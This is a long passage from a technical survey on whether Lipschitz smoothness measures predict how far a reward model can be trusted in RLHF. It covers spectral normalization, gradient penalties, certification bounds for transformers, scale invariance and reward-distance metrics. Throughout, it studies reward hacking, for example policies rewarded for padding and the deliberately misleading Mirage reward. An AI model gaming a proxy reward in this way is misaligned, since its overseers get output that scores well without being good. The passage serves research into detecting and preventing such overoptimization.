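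The bound of 1 also requires every part of the network to have a constant of at most 1. Many modern networks have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve such blocks in a row can have a constant of up to 4,096. In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) applied spectral normalization to critics, which are networks that predict an agent's future reward, but left the first and last layers unnormalized. This stabilized training, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic's constant is at most 1.

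Improved performance doesn't show that smoothness was the cause, either. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) reports that normalizing a single layer greatly improved an agent that plays Atari games, and that changing only how training updated the weights gave most of the same benefit.

### The gradient penalty

A differentiable function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 exactly when its gradient has a length of at most 1 everywhere. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, therefore add a term to the discriminator's loss:

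penalty = 10 · average of (‖∇r(z)‖ − 1)², where z = t·x + (1 − t)·x′.

Here r is the discriminator's score, x is a real image, x′ is a generated one, and t is a random number between 0 and 1. Each z is a blend of the two images. The penalty is 2.5 for a gradient of length 1.5 and 40 for a gradient of length 3.

A gradient of length 0.5 also gets a penalty of 2.5, so the formula penalizes flatness as well as steepness. That suits this kind of GAN, whose ideal discriminator has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere along the lines between matched real and generated images. A reward model should be flat wherever quality doesn't change, so it makes more sense to penalize its gradient only when the length exceeds a chosen limit.

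Either version constrains only the regions it samples. Suppose the score depends on a single number, and real examples lie at 0 and generated ones at 1. All the samples then lie between 0 and 1, so a jump of 100 in the score at 5 is not penalized. Gulrajani and colleagues say that enforcing the limit everywhere is intractable and report that sampling along the lines works well in practice. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that this leaves large parts of the input space unexamined. Miyato and colleagues cite the same weakness as a reason to constrain the weights directly.

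In a GAN, the sample points where the penalty is applied follow the generator as it changes. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, count this dependence on a changing generator as a drawback, along with the extra computation. In imitation learning, the points also follow the policy if developers keep retraining the reward. A reward model trained once, before RLHF begins, gets its sample points from its training data. If the policy later writes very different responses, it reaches parts of the function where the penalty was never applied, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to such responses. Text poses a further problem because there is no text halfway between two answers. Developers could blend the token vectors, but most blends would not correspond to any text.

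Even where a gradient penalty applies, it only discourages violations of the Lipschitz limit on average and doesn't guarantee that the limit holds at every point. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* that standard methods failed to enforce the limit in their experiments. A developer who has used a gradient penalty still has to measure how smooth the reward model is.

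A developer may not need a global limit. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) trains agents inside a learned simulation, and its method needs the predicted future reward to be smooth only near states that the simulation might get wrong. It compares spectral normalization with a local penalty, which is computed by searching around each sampled state for a small shift that changes the prediction a lot. Applying this to a reward model would require knowing roughly which responses the policy will eventually produce.

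### Sharpness-aware minimization

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low under small shifts. An ordinary training step computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights w and moves downhill. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) uses two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g at w, and move uphill by a distance ρ to w′ = w + ρ · g/‖g‖.
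2. Compute the gradient at w′, return to w, and take the downhill step from there using this second gradient.

Suppose a model has one weight, w = 0.01, with ρ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.005. If the loss is 100w², the ordinary gradient is 2, and an ordinary step moves the weight to the minimum at 0. SAM instead uses the gradient at w′ = 0.11, which is 22, so it moves the weight to −0.1. The weight then alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, where the loss is 1. If the loss is w², SAM moves the weight from 0.01 to 0.0089, and it settles close to the minimum. SAM therefore pushes weights out of narrow valleys in the loss and leaves them in wide ones. A network with millions of weights has many other valleys they can move to.

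SAM smooths the training loss with respect to the weights of the network being trained. When used to train a reward model, it flattens the Bradley–Terry loss around that model's weights. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) instead applies SAM to the policy, a language model learning from rewards that a program can check. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the idea to image reward models, flattening their scores with respect to both their weights and the image. Ackermann and colleagues use a related method that penalizes the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and show that it makes the objective locally Lipschitz in those weights.

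A reward model's loss can stay nearly flat as its weights change, even when its scores don't. If the model scores the chosen response 10 points above the rejected one, the pair's loss is about 0.00005. Changing the weights so that the lead falls to 9 points raises the loss by less than 0.0001. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also doesn't limit how quickly the score changes with the input, and some weight changes alter a network's sharpness without changing any score. SAM doesn't guarantee a flat loss either, because its single uphill step may miss a weight change in another direction that raises the loss more.

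### What upper and lower bounds establish

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant supports claims about every input. Suppose a reward model has an upper bound of 10 and scores one response 3 points above another. An edit to one response can reverse the ranking only if it moves that response a distance of at least 0.3. This guarantee is called a certificate. With an upper bound of 531,441, the certificate covers only edits smaller than about 0.0000056, which makes it correct but useless, even if the model is very stable. Brau and colleagues add that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the ranking is wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every edit within that distance.

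To find a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, developers can compute the gradient at many inputs, or run an attack that looks for a small change with a large effect, and take the steepest slope they find. Brau and colleagues give an example of an ordinary image classifier that scored its chosen class 10.2 points above the runner-up. Moving the image by a distance of about 0.07 erased the lead, so the lead's Lipschitz constant is at least about 146. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 was certified to keep its chosen class for the same image under any change smaller than 0.24.

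The guarantees in the previous section need upper bounds, while the test that detects errors needs only a lower bound. Mou and colleagues report a constant of 2.2 for their evaluator, but it comes from sampled pairs, so it is only a lower bound. Unsampled pairs may have steeper slopes, so the evaluator's error could grow by more than 3.82 per unit of distance.

A low result may also just mean that the search was poor. Many defences against adversarial examples looked robust until researchers attacked them with better search algorithms. A developer who reports "the largest gradient we found was 2" should also report how thoroughly they searched, and ideally show that the same search finds steep slopes in a model known to have them.

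Some supposed upper bounds are too low. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because a matrix can't stretch any vector by a factor greater than its norm. If developers stop at 2.96 in the example above, the normalized layer still has a norm of about 1.013. The norms of twelve such layers multiply to about 1.17, although the developers believe the product is 1. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. They also describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits even though adversarial examples existed within the certified distance.

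Randomized smoothing doesn't require analysing the network's layers. Developers add random noise to the input many times and combine the outputs, and the combined output is provably smooth whatever the network's internal structure. But the guarantee doesn't cover the original network's output, and it holds only with high probability. Certifying one image also takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, according to *LipNeXt* (2026).

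### Why transformers are harder to bound

Language reward models are transformers, which process text using attention. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, where the weights depend on the dot products between the vectors. Because the input determines both the weights and the values they average, the output's sensitivity to the input can grow without limit.

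Standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, a result that *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) credits to Kim and colleagues (2021). For example, suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional representations q, a and −a. In the simplest form of attention, the output for the first token is the average of the three numbers with weights proportional to e^(q·q), e^(q·a) and e^(−q·a). At q = 0, the slope of the output with respect to q is (1 + 2a²)/3, which grows without limit as a increases. It is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100.

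The Lipschitz constant is finite on bounded inputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) uses this to justify assuming that reward models are Lipschitz. The assumption is reasonable for a theorem, but it doesn't specify the size of the constant, which can be enormous. Transformers usually keep their internal vectors bounded by layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. If a vector's entries are nearly equal, the rescaling magnifies the small differences between them. Programmers add a small number to avoid dividing by zero, and when that number is 0.00001, the differences can be magnified up to about 316 times. A twelve-layer transformer typically normalizes 24 times, so multiplying the maximum magnifications alone gives about 10⁶⁰.

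One version of attention uses squared distances instead of dot products. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), its Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on the size of the inputs but still depends on the length of the text. An architecture called LipsFormer replaces attention, layer normalization and residual connections with Lipschitz versions, but it doesn't limit the weight matrices during training, so its bound can grow large.

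In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limit the network's Lipschitz constant. They cap the norm of the weights after every training step, divide the dot products in attention by a larger number than usual, and remove layer normalization. They also replace each residual sum with a weighted average, which in a network with N layers gives the input a weight of (N − 1)/N and the block's output a weight of 1/N. Blocks with a constant of 1 then no longer double the bound. To compute the bound, they first work out how large the internal vectors can become, since this limits the sensitivity of attention, and then combine the bounds for each layer one at a time.

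They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and tested how often the models predicted the next token correctly:

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (standard transformer) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

Matching the standard model took four times as much text and left no useful guarantee. With weight norms of 16, a single feedforward block can stretch distances by up to 227 times, and the larger vectors also loosen the bound on attention. A certificate based on a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would protect a ranking only against changes far smaller than the computer's rounding errors.

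The accurate model may still be fairly smooth. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it operates far from the worst case, but the size of internal values doesn't measure sensitivity, so the true constant remains unknown. On easier tasks, a model can have a tight bound and still perform well. A 2-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and a lower loss than a larger standard model, although the larger model may have been poorly tuned.

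Later progress has come mainly in vision. *LipNeXt* scales certified image classifiers to billions of parameters. It uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly, and a fixed shifting operation that combines information from different parts of the image. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design for images. They consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

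### Attempts with language reward models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language reward model with spectral normalization and tested it for overoptimization. The accuracy figures above are for next-token prediction, so it is also unknown how much accuracy a tight bound would sacrifice in ranking responses. The loss could be smaller, because a reward model outputs one number rather than a choice among thousands of tokens. But developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, and a tightly bounded one would start with much less knowledge of language.

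Normalizing only the final layer, the head, would be easy. It would limit how fast the score changes with the model's internal representation of a response, but small edits to the text could still change that representation greatly.

Other constraints on language reward models don't bound a Lipschitz constant. The penalty in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* compares running scores at neighbouring tokens of one response, not the scores of two similar responses. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, which discourages extreme scores but allows steep slopes between moderate ones. Lambert observes that many regularization methods for RLHF appear in the literature and then disappear from the next generation of models, while the KL penalty remains.

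Ono and colleagues come closest to a certificate by calculating how far the reward model's weights must move before a response's score crosses its group's average. Including all the weights requires a separate gradient for each response, which ran out of memory even with fairly small reward models. They therefore consider only changes to the head, where the score is linear in the weights and the calculation is exact.

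They also tested whether the head's certificate predicts other kinds of stability. In a 1-billion-parameter reward model that scores summaries, they perturbed all the weights and, separately, added noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens. Responses with larger certified distances stayed on the same side of the average more often, with rank correlations of 0.72 for the weights and 0.67 for the input noise. So a calculation on the last layer, which takes little compute, helps predict input smoothness. But these correlations compare responses scored by one reward model, so they don't show whether a developer could use the calculation to determine which of two reward models is smoother.

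## Does the measure depend on the scale of the reward?

A Lipschitz constant is measured in points of reward per unit of distance, and a developer can change the size of a point. Suppose a reward model scores responses from 0 to 10 and has a Lipschitz constant of 4. Dividing every score by 10 lowers the constant to 0.4 without changing how the model ranks any pair of responses.

### What multiplying the score changes

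Multiplying a reward by c > 0 multiplies the difference between any two scores by c, so it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by c. Best-of-n still picks the same response, so the true reward peaks and falls at the same values of n. Two reward models that differ only in scale are therefore equally trustworthy under best-of-n, even if one has a Lipschitz constant a thousand times smaller.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the scale matters only in relation to the weight λ of the penalty. If we multiply both by c, the objective becomes

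average c·r − cλ · KL = c · (average r − λ · KL),

and the same policy maximizes it. If λ stays put, multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing λ by c. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.1 and an error of half a point, dividing the scores by 10 cuts the overrated response's excess weight from a factor of 148 to 1.6. The flatter reward model seems to resist reward hacking, but the original would do just as well with λ = 1. An experiment that compares a smoothed reward model with an ordinary one at the same λ may therefore be measuring only the strength of the KL penalty. Plotting true reward against KL divergence for a range of λ avoids this, because a change of scale moves a policy along the curve without moving the curve.

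A penalty on gradients needs the opposite correction. Ackermann and colleagues maximize J − γ · ‖∇J‖², where J is the average proxy reward and the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. Replacing J by cJ and γ by γ′ gives

cJ − γ′c² · ‖∇J‖² = c · (J − γ′c · ‖∇J‖²),

so γ′ must equal γ/c to keep the same optimum. In one of their experiments, a language model judges answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Converting this to a scale from 0 to 1 means c = 1/4, so a developer would have to divide a KL weight by 4 but multiply γ by 4. Their algorithm also shifts the policy's weights by ε · ∇J to estimate the penalty's effect, and ε needs dividing by c as well. They search for the best penalty strength separately for each model size, which takes care of the scale in their own comparisons. But their values of γ would not carry over to a reward model with different units, and neither would any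 threshold for a "dangerous" gradient norm.

Some algorithms cancel the effect of c. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation by c, so the result doesn't change. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, so the scale still matters in their experiments.

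Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how far apart a group's scores were, which bears on smoothness. In a group of two responses, scores of 1.00 and 1.02 normalize to −1 and 1, and so do scores of 1 and 5. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning safe trajectories, points out that this weights each group by one over its standard deviation, which can distort training when the size of a reward is meant to express its priority. When answers are either right or wrong and the policy is right with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a small improvement in p then counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99.

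*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme example of this amplification in a recommendation system. The reward for recommending an item was the share of people who had named it. When only one recommendation in a group matched a named item, it got the same boost whether one person out of 40 had named that item or all 40 had. In one run, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. This is a worst case, since another model trained normally once the method also controlled for length. Still, GRPO can make a very flat reward steep again wherever the responses in a group score nearly alike.

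### What sets the scale of a trained reward model

The size of a point does have a meaning under the Bradley–Terry loss, because the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people prefer one response to the other. For example, if people prefer response a to response b 88% of the time, the loss is lowest when a scores about 2 points higher. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons with this kind of noise reveal the sizes of reward differences, while error-free comparisons reveal only which response has the higher reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result for noisy comparisons requires people's mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly.

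It also depends on how noisy the annotators are. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model from a true quality plus random error. If the error has scale b, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ((quality of a − quality of b) / b),

and the learned reward is quality divided by b. Suppose quality rises by 2 points per unit of distance. Careful annotators with b = 1 lead to a reward model with a slope of 2, and careless ones with b = 2 lead to a slope of 1. The model trained on worse data looks twice as smooth.

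Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) face the same ambiguity in *The Missing Coefficients* when they infer the weight a user gives to each of several rewards. Doubling all the weights and the assumed noise doesn't change any predicted choice, so they require the weights to sum to one. They also standardize each reward first, because rewards from different sources come in different units.

Real preference datasets determine the scale less precisely than this theory suggests. As Sun and colleagues note, people usually compare each pair of responses only once, so the data contain a single verdict where the theory assumes a percentage. If a large network can rank every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so no finite scale minimizes it. For instance, raising the preferred response's lead in each pair from 1 point to 5 cuts the loss from 0.31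 to 0.007.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that if a classifier's loss on the training data tends to zero, its Lipschitz constant tends to infinity. The same holds for reward models because a loss near zero requires a very large lead on every pair, and a lead of m between two responses a distance d apart means a slope of at least m/d. Béthune and colleagues also observed this growth in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Over 25 passes through the data, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold while its accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%.

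In practice, early stopping and regularization halt this growth. One common regularizer adds β times the square of each score to the loss. For a single pair of responses, the loss is then lowest when the preferred response's lead, m, satisfies σ(−m) = βm. The lead is about 3.9 points with β = 0.005 and about 2.1 with β = 0.05. Increasing the penalty tenfold nearly halves the apparent slope between the two responses but doesn't change which one scores higher. A Lipschitz constant reported without the number of training passes, the regularization and the annotators' consistency is therefore weak evidence about the reward model's judgment.

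### Capping the slope amounts to setting a temperature

Developers might hope to escape the problem by training every reward model under the same cap, for example a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Béthune and colleagues show why this isn't enough. Any network with a finite constant L gives the same decisions after dividing its outputs by L, and the divided network has a constant of 1. What the cap restricts is the loss. Béthune and colleagues multiply the network's output by a "temperature" τ inside the loss, which for a reward model means minimizing

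−log σ(τ · (r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

Only the product of the cap and the temperature τ affects what the network learns. Training with a cap of 1 and τ = 5 is therefore the same problem as training with a cap of 5 and τ = 1, apart from the units of the final score.

That product does matter. With a cap of 1 and τ = 1, the rewards of two responses 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1, so the model can never predict a preference stronger than 52% between them. The model will then miss fine distinctions so that it can fit large ones. In a toy dataset where each class had one large cluster and one small one, networks trained at a low temperature fit only the large clusters, as if the small ones were noise, while networks trained at a higher temperature fit both.

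The default setting of τ = 1 partly explains why networks with capped slopes have a reputation for poor accuracy. Béthune and colleagues tuned the temperature, or the equivalent setting in another loss, and reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a small network whose constant was at most 1. Changing the temperature traded accuracy against certified robustness. They also trained a network under the same cap on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using randomly assigned labels. It reproduced 99.96% of those labels, so a network can satisfy the cap while memorizing labels unrelated to the images.

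These results are for classification, where accuracy depends only on which output is largest. A policy learning from a reward also responds to the sizes of the scores, so the cap may affect RLHF in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. A developer would need to vary the temperature and the KL weight to separate these effects from a change of units.

### Other changes that preserve preferences

Scaling is the simplest of several changes that can alter a reward's slopes without altering what people or policies would choose.

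Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of the Bradley–Terry probabilities for responses to that prompt. It doesn't change the optimal policy either, because a policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it receives. But if two prompts differ by a comma and the reward model adds 50 points to the scores for only one of them, the model will seem extremely jagged to a developer who computes slopes across prompts. The developer can avoid this by comparing only responses to the same prompt, unless the training data includes comparisons across prompts. Sun and colleagues study such comparisons, which constrain the scores for different prompts relative to each other.

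Any increasing transformation of the scores, such as cubing them or taking their exponential, preserves their ranking. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response needs to be right only up to such a transformation. Such a transformation is a more serious problem for a smoothness measure than a change of units, because it can flatten one part of the function and steepen another, which dividing by a single number can't undo.

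Tasks with many steps allow another change, called potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ of the agent's state, and let g be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + g · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs, because the discounted g · Φ(s′) from one step offsets the −Φ(s) of the next. Only −Φ(starting state) is left, and the agent can't influence that, so the best policies are the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved a converse, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) restates. Any other additive change will alter the best policies for some reward and some environment. Φ can be any function of the state, so it can be as jagged as we like. For an agent moving along a line,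 Φ(s) = sin(1000s) adds slopes of up to 1,000 to the reward without changing the best behaviour. Rewards for each step or token can be changed in this way, but there is little room to do so when a finished response gets a single score.

### When an increasing transformation changes the outcome

Reinforcement learning maximizes an average, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their ranking. Suppose one policy always scores 5, and another scores 0 or 9 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring the scores keeps them in the same order, but the second policy now has the higher average, 40.5 against 25. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between gambles determine the total reward up to a positive scale and a shift, and that no other transformation preserves all of these preferences.

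Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, show how large the effect can be. They replaced each score r by the average of σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward model's score for a response from the starting policy to the same prompt, and the average covers several such responses. For any one prompt this is an increasing transformation, so the ranking stays the same. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, for one pass through the data. Another language model then compared its answers with the starting policy's on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0:

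| Reward used in training | Win rate against starting policy |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.37% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.12% |
| Score minus running minimum, divided by running range | 70.93% |
| Sigmoid of score minus reference score | 75.37% |

The two middle rows are both linear rescalings at any given moment, yet one policy won about 71% of comparisons and the other almost none. The scale argument predicts this gap. The range of a set of scores is larger than its standard deviation, so dividing by the range produces smaller rewards, and with the KL weight held at 0.005, smaller rewards make the penalty relatively stronger. Raising the KL weight on the raw scores from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues prefer the explanation that large rewards are hard for PPO's critic to predict and so make training unstable. Both explanations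 may be true.

Unlike a linear rescaling, the sigmoid can preserve a strong incentive to avoid poor responses while removing nearly all the incentive to raise scores that are already high. Suppose the reference score is 0, the KL weight is 0.005, and two responses score 6 and 10. Optimizing the raw score raises the probability of the second response relative to the first by a factor of e^800. After the sigmoid, their rewards differ by only 0.0024 and the factor is 1.6. For responses that score 0 and 1, the factor after the sigmoid is still about e^46. In these experiments, the win rate under the raw score collapsed once the proxy reward passed about 6.

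The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so it also reduces the Lipschitz constant to at most a quarter of its original value. But dividing the scores by 4 would achieve the same reduction, and would only lower the factor of e^800 to e^200. The constant doesn't measure where the reward flattens out, which is the feature that matters. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two passes, the policy trained with min–max scaling deteriorated and the one trained with the sigmoid did not.

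Fu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the sigmoid gives the policy gradient the lowest variance of any smooth, strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1. As stated, this can't be right, because the sigmoid multiplied by 0.01 is also such a function and gives the policy gradient one ten-thousandth of the variance. The experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

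Whether transforming the reward matters depends on the training algorithm. Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) generates two responses and uses the reward model only to pick the better one, so an increasing transformation has no effect. GRPO cancels linear rescalings but not nonlinear ones, and Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid slightly improved its results late in training.

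### Measures that ignore the scale

Dividing one quantity in reward points by another removes the reward units. The most natural choice is to divide the preference margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, by the Lipschitz constant. A margin of 1.2 with a constant of 0.4 gives 3, and so does a margin of 12 with a constant of 4. This ratio is the distance that a certificate guarantees. A developer could instead divide the constant by the standard deviation of the scores for the starting policy's responses to a prompt. GRPO already rescales the reward in a similar way.

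The earlier example, in which responses differ only in their amount of detail x, shows what these ratios can and can't detect. Here x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The only labelled pair compares x = 1 with x = 0, and people prefer x = 1.

| Score | Lipschitz constant | Margin ÷ constant | Constant ÷ standard deviation | Best-of-n picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | Most detail |
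| 10x | 10 | 1 | 1 | Most detail |
| Percentile of x (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.38 | Most detail |
| e^x | Infinite | 0 | Infinite | Most detail |
| −x | 1 | −1 | 1 | Least detail |
| Constant | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | Any response |

Both ratios stay the same when every score is multiplied by 10, and neither gives a constant score credit for being perfectly flat. But the reward functions in the first four rows always favor the same response and still get different values, so both ratios can change under an increasing transformation. Converting every score to a percentile before measuring would fix this, but it would also compress the top 1% of responses into a hundredth of the scale, and strong optimization selects from those responses.

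Another weakness of the standard deviation ratio is that it gives any straight line the best possible value, including the reversed one in the table. If responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of their scores is at most L · s. Linear scores reach that limit, so their ratio is 1/s. A small standard deviation may also be informative in itself, since reward variance is another possible predictor of how optimization will go.

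The margin ratio does detect the reversal, but only because it uses a human label. Averaging it over many pairs can let a few large margins outweigh many small mistakes. If a linear score ranks one pair correctly by 10 points and nine pairs wrongly by 1 point each, its average margin is 0.1. Reversing the score would get nine of the ten pairs right but lower the average to −0.1. Béthune and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers. For some datasets, every network that maximizes the average certified distance, with mistakes counted as negative, does barely better than chance.

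Neither ratio detects overoptimization outside the labelled range. In the earlier example where detail beyond x = 1 is padding, the score x gets the top value in both columns but still rewards the policy for padding. A developer also has to estimate the Lipschitz constant. Estimating it from sampled slopes makes the margin ratio too high, and using the upper bounds available for transformers makes the ratio nearly zero.

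### Standardized distances between rewards

Some researchers use standardization to measure accuracy directly. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) of Gleave and colleagues gives the distance between two reward functions. It begins by removing any potential-based shaping, replacing R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [g · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − g · R(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are independent random states and actions. If shaping raises Φ(s), the first term falls and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that if S and S′ follow different distributions, a constant remains, which the next step ignores. That step computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale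 and shaping, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze with a known true reward. A reward learned from preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.057 from the true reward, and policies trained on it had a return of −5.57, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned by adversarial imitation learning had distances of 0.40 and 0.89, and policies trained on them had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

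They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the measure misleading. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was below 0.0001 on expert transitions, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random transitions. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. EPIC therefore predicts reward hacking only if it is computed on transitions that include those an optimized policy will reach.

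The same thing happens in the padding example. For a score given once per response, the correlation within a prompt can be used in place of EPIC. Under the starting policy, the correlation between x and the true reward is 0.85, which gives a distance of 0.27. After reinforcement learning has moved the policy 4.5 nats away, the correlation is −0.99 and the distance is 0.997.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that broader transitions create a problem for EPIC, whose first step evaluates learned rewards on combinations of states absent from their training data, where their values are unreliable. Its alternative, DARD, uses knowledge of which states can follow which.

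*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a plain distance between rewards is misleading because it depends on their scale. R and 1,000R are far apart although they rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close although they rank policies in opposite orders. STARC metrics remove shaping, along with changes that average out over an action's possible outcomes, and then divide by the size of what is left. The resulting distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. It also gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible loss of true reward, relative to the range that policies can achieve. EPIC has an upper bound too, but it grows with the size of the raw reward, which shaping can inflate without changing that range.

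In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a standard STARC metric, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The method of dividing out the scale mattered greatly. When Skalse and colleagues kept EPIC's first step but used the largest values to normalize and compare the results, the correlation fell from 0.778 to 0.052. In a continuous robot-arm task, sampling noise made the estimated distances too large. Two equivalent rewards came out 0.90 apart instead of 0, although an opposite reward was farther away, at 1.71.

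EPIC and STARC solve the problem of scale, but they need the true reward or a good substitute for it, which a developer usually lacks outside a benchmark. Smoothness can help extend that information but doesn't replace it. For example, EPIC's guarantee for continuous environments assumes Lipschitz rewards, so that agreement on sampled transitions carries over to nearby ones. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between many learned rewards and trusting the largest cluster. But reward models trained on similar comparisons can share a mistake, such as overvaluing long answers, and would then cluster together.

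## Can the same reward model be rewritten to look smoother?

Dividing a reward model's scores by 10 makes the model look smoother, but it changes the scores. Some changes to a neural network's weights, called reparameterizations, leave every score the same. They can't affect best-of-n or what a policy learns from the scores, so they can't make a reward model more or less trustworthy. If a reparameterization changes a smoothness measure, that measure partly describes how the network stores its function.

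### Moving scale between layers

The best-known version of this argument is in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). Many researchers believed that a network does better on new data if its training loss stays low when its weights shift a little. Dinh and colleagues pointed out a problem with applying this idea to ReLU networks, which take the positive part of each number between layers. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so you can multiply one layer's weights by α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the function.

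The effect appears even in a reward model with two weights, r(x) = v · relu(w · x). When x and w are positive, the score is vwx. At x = 1, its derivative is v with respect to w and w with respect to v, so the squared length of the weight gradient is v² + w².

| w | v | Score at x = 1 | Squared weight gradient | Highest score after a weight shift of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.15 |
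| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 2.00 |

The two rows give the same score for every x, yet one looks about 50 times sharper than the other.

Measures based on a loss have the same problem. Suppose the correct score at x = 1 is 1, and the loss is the squared error. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the loss's curvature along each weight. Here it equals 2(v² + w²), which is 4 for the first row and 200.02 for the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that in any ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can push the largest curvature at a minimum above any number you choose, provided the curvature isn't already zero.

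The paper also considers an older definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region of weights around a minimum where the loss stays low. By this definition every minimum is infinitely flat. In the example, the region is a strip around the curve vw = 1. The strip's width shrinks only in proportion to 1/w as w grows, so its area is infinite.

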